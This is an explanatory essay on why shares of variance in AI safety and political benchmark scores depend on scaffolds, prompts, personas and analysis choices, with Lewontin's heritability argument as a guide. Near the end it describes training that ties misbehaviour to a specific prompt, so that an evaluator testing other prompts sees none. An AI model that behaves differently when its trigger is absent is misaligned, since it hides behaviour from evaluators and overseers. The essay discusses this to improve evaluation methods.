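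To measure the effect of the scaffold, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two meaningfully different scaffolds, and reporting the variance between models, the variance between scaffolds, the interaction and the number of ranking reversals. However, two scaffolds give limited support for a general claim about models. In the worked example, two configurations with 300 items give a coefficient of 0.72.

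Publishing the score for every combination tested, with the number of items and repeats, would let readers calculate the interactions and reversals themselves. This takes almost no extra work once the tests are done, and it is more useful than reporting only a share of variance.

### One scaffold for every model

A leaderboard can avoid much of the problem by running every model in the same scaffold, so that no developer gains an advantage from a better scaffold of its own. SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, has a standard scaffold, and the research group Epoch AI recommends the mini-SWE-agent scaffold for comparing models.

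Zhang and colleagues accept this as a valid way to compare models, but the result is a ranking in that scaffold only. Any standard scaffold contains design choices that may suit some models better than others. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Adding one search tool to otherwise identical software reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5. If a leaderboard uses only one scaffold, adding tasks does not raise the ceiling of 0.69 in the worked example.

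A standard scaffold works best as one column in a larger table of results. It gives every developer a common reference point, and the results from other configurations show how much the ranking depends on that scaffold.

### Official guidance and system cards

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. It focuses on models' capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. In a response to the draft, Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability* asks NIST to widen that scope and make reliability a separate objective of evaluation.

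According to Gringras, neither the NIST draft nor the European Union's AI Act requires developers to repeat safety benchmarks inside scaffolds or in a second answer format. NIST describes suitable statistical methods in a separate report, AI 800-3.

International guidance leaves a similar gap. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes NAAIMES (2026), the first best-practice document from a network of government institutes, including those of the United States, Japan and Kenya. The document excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results. It refers readers to other guidance, including AI 800-2, for questions such as scaffold design.

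Whether developers test a model with a scaffold depends on the kind of risk. Gringras notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but not when they measure the bias, truthfulness and refusal scores in their model cards (the documents they publish with new models, also called system cards).

Researchers often leave out basic details too. Anand audited papers that compared AI systems using a model as the judge. About 91% named the judge, but only 39% gave its exact version and 20% reported whether the evaluation was repeated. Gringras cites a separate audit of 4,766 papers, only 18.4% of which gave the evaluation date. Without a version or date, nobody can be sure of repeating the test on the same weights, because a provider can change the model it offers under a given name.

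## Why do studies report such different shares, and what can a share show?

Two studies from 2026 each gave seven language models 8Values, a 70-item political questionnaire, and calculated how much of the variation in economic scores the choice of model explained. The share was 2.5% in the study by Bućan and colleagues and 98.1% in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues. The studies differed mainly in their prompts. The models and settings are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because five developers, including OpenAI and Google, had a model in both studies, and both used a temperature of 0.7.

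### The levels being compared

Sakhawat and colleagues changed only the sentence before each question. They used ten similar versions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition", which together explained 0.4% of the variation. Bućan and colleagues had the models play political characters, some of them hardline ideologues, and these personas explained 88%.

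The models may differ from each other by similar amounts in both studies. In a separate test of 26 models with one fixed prompt, Sakhawat and colleagues found average economic scores between 48 and 76 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other study, the most extreme left-wing and right-wing personas moved average scores to about 8 points from one end of the scale and 11 points from the other, or about 80 points apart. A 28-point range between models can account for nearly all the variation when prompts hardly change the scores, but for very little when prompts move them by 80 points.

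Leaving out a few cells can also change the shares, as the invented three-by-three table of unsafe responses shows. The remaining cells keep the same scores in every row below.

| Cells analysed | Model | Configuration | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 33% | 58% | 10% |
| Without configuration 1 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Without model C | 14% | 68% | 17% |

Without configuration 1, the configurations' averages span 8 points instead of 16, and the configuration's share falls by about half. Without model C, the models' averages span 6 points instead of 12, and the model's share falls by more than half.

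A statistically significant effect can still account for a tiny share of the variation. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that prompt phrasing significantly influenced scores on a similar questionnaire. Sakhawat and colleagues attributed only 0.5% of the variation on the economic axis of the same test to phrasing. The two findings are compatible because even a very small effect becomes significant with enough data.

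### Single answers or averages

Shares also depend on whether the analysis uses single answers or average scores. Suppose a scaffold lowers the rate of safe answers from 75% to 67.7%, about the size of the map-reduce effect that Gringras measured. If half of the answers come from each condition, the overall rate is 71.35%, and each condition is 3.65 points away from it. For single safe-or-unsafe answers:

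variance between conditions: 0.0365² = 0.00133

total variance: 0.7135 × 0.2865 = 0.2044

share: 0.00133 ÷ 0.2044 = 0.65%

Nearly all the variance arises because each answer is scored either 0 or 1. If every score is an average over many answers, most of that variance cancels out. The next table gives the scaffold's share when the evaluator repeats the test many times with new items.

| Answers averaged into each score | Scaffold's share |
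|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 500 | 77% |
| 2,000 | 93% |

The scaffold causes the same 7.3-point loss in every row. Even a fall from 75% to 50% would explain only 6.7% of the variance across single answers. The share can be even smaller for rare harm. If one configuration raises the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, it makes them a hundred times as common but explains only 0.5% of the variance.

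The ratio between two shares changes much less than the shares themselves. In Gringras's data, the benchmark explains about 33 times as much variance as the scaffold, and averaging the answers within each cell would leave that ratio roughly the same. But the ratio depends on which benchmarks and scaffolds he chose. The benchmark's share is high partly because models did far worse on the sycophancy test than on the others. A model can be both unbiased and sycophantic, so a large benchmark share doesn't mean the benchmarks are unreliable.

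### Different formulas and confounded designs

Partial η² leaves the other factors out of the denominator, so it can make the same result look very different. These are three ways to report the effect of the model in the persona experiment by Bućan and colleagues:

| Measure | Value for the model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary η² | 2.5% |
| Partial η², with the interaction counted as residual | 21% |
| Partial η², with the interaction as a separate term | 72% |

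A reader who compared the 72% with somebody else's ordinary η² could conclude that the model mattered a great deal. If a paper gives F values, a reader can check which version it reports:

partial η² = (F × df) ÷ (F × df + residual df)

Gupta and Tanwisuth reported a value of 0.286 for the effect of prompt family on willingness to refuse. This value is a partial η², since the formula for partial η² gives (16.61 × 7) ÷ (16.61 × 7 + 290) = 0.286.

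Shares can also differ because a study's design doesn't separate the factors, as on agent leaderboards where many models appear in only one scaffold. The scoring method can also change the results. Gringras reports that detecting refusals by keyword, instead of with a judge model, would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

### Lewontin's argument about heritability

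Even when two studies match on all these choices, a share doesn't measure how much of a behaviour comes from the weights. Geneticists have had a similar argument about heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences in a population. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Richard Lewontin criticised the idea that high heritability makes a trait hard to change through the environment. He pointed out that if this were true, inherited metabolic disorders would be incurable.

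Lewontin compared two ways for two people to build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each person's contribution by counting bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. Genes and environments work together in the second way, so a person's height can't be divided into centimetres from genes and centimetres from environment.

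Analysis of variance avoids this problem by measuring how much of the *difference* between individuals is associated with differences in their genes or environments. Lewontin's equation has the same form as the sum for a model's score, with genotype in place of model and environment in place of configuration. He called the result local because it depends on which genotypes and environments are common in the population at the time.

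He argued that researchers need the norm of reaction, which gives the trait that each genotype develops in each environment, to find out what causes what. In one example, two genotypes have the same average over all temperatures, but one does better in the cold and the other in the heat. If most of the population lives in the cold, an analysis of variance will show a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction. Over the full range of temperatures, it will show a strong interaction and no overall effect of genotype.

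Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total. This happens in the invented example where model A refuses 90% of harmful requests under one prompt and 60% under the other, and model B refuses 70% under both. The variance of the four refusal rates is 119. If a company stops using model B, there is no variation between models, but the total variance rises to 225 because model A's refusal rate changes with the prompt, while model B's did not.

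Lewontin allowed an exception when the effects of genes and environments simply add up, because the difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment. If the same holds for AI models, a 6-point gap between two models would carry over to a new configuration. The shares could still change, because a more extreme set of configurations would increase the configuration's share. A small interaction in one study is weak evidence that effects add up in general, because a narrow range of environments tends to hide interactions. In fruit fly data that Lewontin replotted, the ranking of genetic lines by larval survival often changed between 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C.

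Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, wrote that some research still didn't take Lewontin's correct observations seriously enough. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticised Lewontin's examples for blurring statistical effects with measurable factors. The same distinction matters for AI. A model effect of 6 points is a difference between average scores, not a measurable property such as the number of parameters or the amount of refusal training. Finding out which property is responsible takes another experiment.

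Lewontin noted that nobody can test the same human genotype in many environments. AI evaluators have a big advantage here because they can test the same open-weight model in many configurations. The resulting table of scores is the model's norm of reaction over those configurations.

### Prompts work through the weights

A system prompt can affect behaviour only through weights that respond to it, and much of that response comes from training. Sakhawat and colleagues note that base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, often fail to give a properly formatted answer, so the researchers used the probabilities that these models assigned to each answer option. Instruction-tuned versions also gave different answers. The economic score was 41.0 for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 62.2 for the instruction-tuned version, and for the 70B model the scores were 50.6 and 66.0.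 The 88% share for personas therefore describes models already trained to follow instructions.

Models also differ in how far the same prompts move them. In a follow-up experiment, Bućan and colleagues used four personas, each combining an economic position with a view on government authority. They plotted each model's average position under each persona on a political map and joined the four points. The resulting shapes covered 31% to 39% of the map for Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi, but only 13% to 15% for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini.

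Training can even tie a behaviour to a particular prompt. Developers do this deliberately in *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for an unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. In a toy experiment from *Inoculation Prompting*, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction added during training was "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English, but in capitals.

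A trained behaviour can depend on a prompt that doesn't mention it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a behaviour conditionalized if it is much stronger when the prompt contains a pattern from training than across a variety of prompts without it. In one experiment, they trained models to answer in French and in a playful tone, with an irrelevant sentence before each request. Without that sentence, the models showed less of at least one trait, and in some tests they showed neither. The effect isn't universal, since irrelevant prompts made the trained behaviour carry over better in another experiment. They also used fairly weak models and ran each condition with only one random seed.

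This kind of training makes it especially hard to read a share as a cause. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model so that it misbehaves in 80% of runs with its training prompt and never with any other prompt. The original model never misbehaves. An evaluator who compares the two would get these shares:

| Prompts tested | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt and one other | 33% | 33% | 33% |
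| Training prompt and nine others | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| Nine others only | no variation | no variation | no variation |

The misbehaviour requires both the fine-tuning and the prompt, so neither 33% nor 5% is the "true" contribution of the weights. In the last row, the evaluator would see no difference between the models, although one of them has learned to misbehave.

Testing prompts worded like the training prompt may not be enough to find a suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similar wording only partly predicts whether the behaviour returns. The behaviour is more likely to return when a new prompt produces activity inside the model similar to what the training prompt produces.

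### Differences between models that the average hides

A model's main effect can also understate how much models differ, because it only counts differences between their average scores. If one model refuses medical requests and another refuses requests about weapons, they may have the same refusal rate. The difference will appear in the interaction between model and item. When every model has the same configuration, this interaction reflects differences between the weights just as the main effect does.

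Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, measured this interaction by asking ten open-weight models to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, exciting, moral or masculine each word was. Every model rated every word five times on each scale, giving about 74.9 million valid ratings. They analysed each scale separately with this equation:

rating = overall mean + word + model + model × word + residual

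The word term captures the pattern of ratings that the models share, and the model term captures a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The interaction captures a model's unusual rating of a particular word, and the five repeats make it possible to separate this from chance. Averaged over the scales, the word explained 32.1% of the variance and the interaction 16.9%. The interaction's share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word was to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it was. In simulated data with no real interaction, that share stayed below 0.033%.

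A model's unusual opinions were also related to one another. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's deviations on one scale from either its own deviations on the other 13 scales or those of another model. On average, the model's own deviations explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as the other model's, depending on the model.

Kriegmair and Wulff studied word ratings rather than safety behaviour, and used one fixed set of instructions for each scale. They leave open whether the differences would persist in other contexts or predict what the models do in practice. But their results show how much an evaluator could miss by looking only at average scores.

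### What shares are still good for

Lewontin's argument rules out reading a share as the proportion of a behaviour that the weights cause, but shares may still help people make decisions within a stated range of models and deployments. Choosing between models is a practical form of selection, and Lewontin accepted that analysis of variance can help predict how selection will change a population. He considered this an academic question in human genetics, though, and thought it required a finer breakdown of the genetic variance.

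In the pilot example with one configuration and 300 items, the generalizability coefficient was 0.60. If a model scores 10 points safer than average in that test, its expected lead across the whole range of configurations is 0.60 × 10 = 6 points. With four configurations, the coefficient is 0.81 and the expected lead is about 8 points. An operator can use these figures to decide whether the safer model is worth a higher price, without knowing why it is safer.

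Shares can also show where more testing would help. Someone checking the political leanings of products that give their models strong personas should spend most of their effort on the system prompts, because the choice of model explained little in the persona experiment. If the products use no personas and differ only in how they phrase questions, the results from Sakhawat and colleagues are more relevant, and comparing models is a better use of that effort.

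If the interaction is large, a ranking may not carry over to other configurations. Even if it is small, the ranking can be expected to hold only for configurations like those tested. Bućan and colleagues gave their hardline personas the same weight as their moderate ones, but few operators would deploy a hardline persona, so the 88% share probably overstates how much ordinary system prompts change political answers. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing configurations that operators use and weighting them by how common they are.
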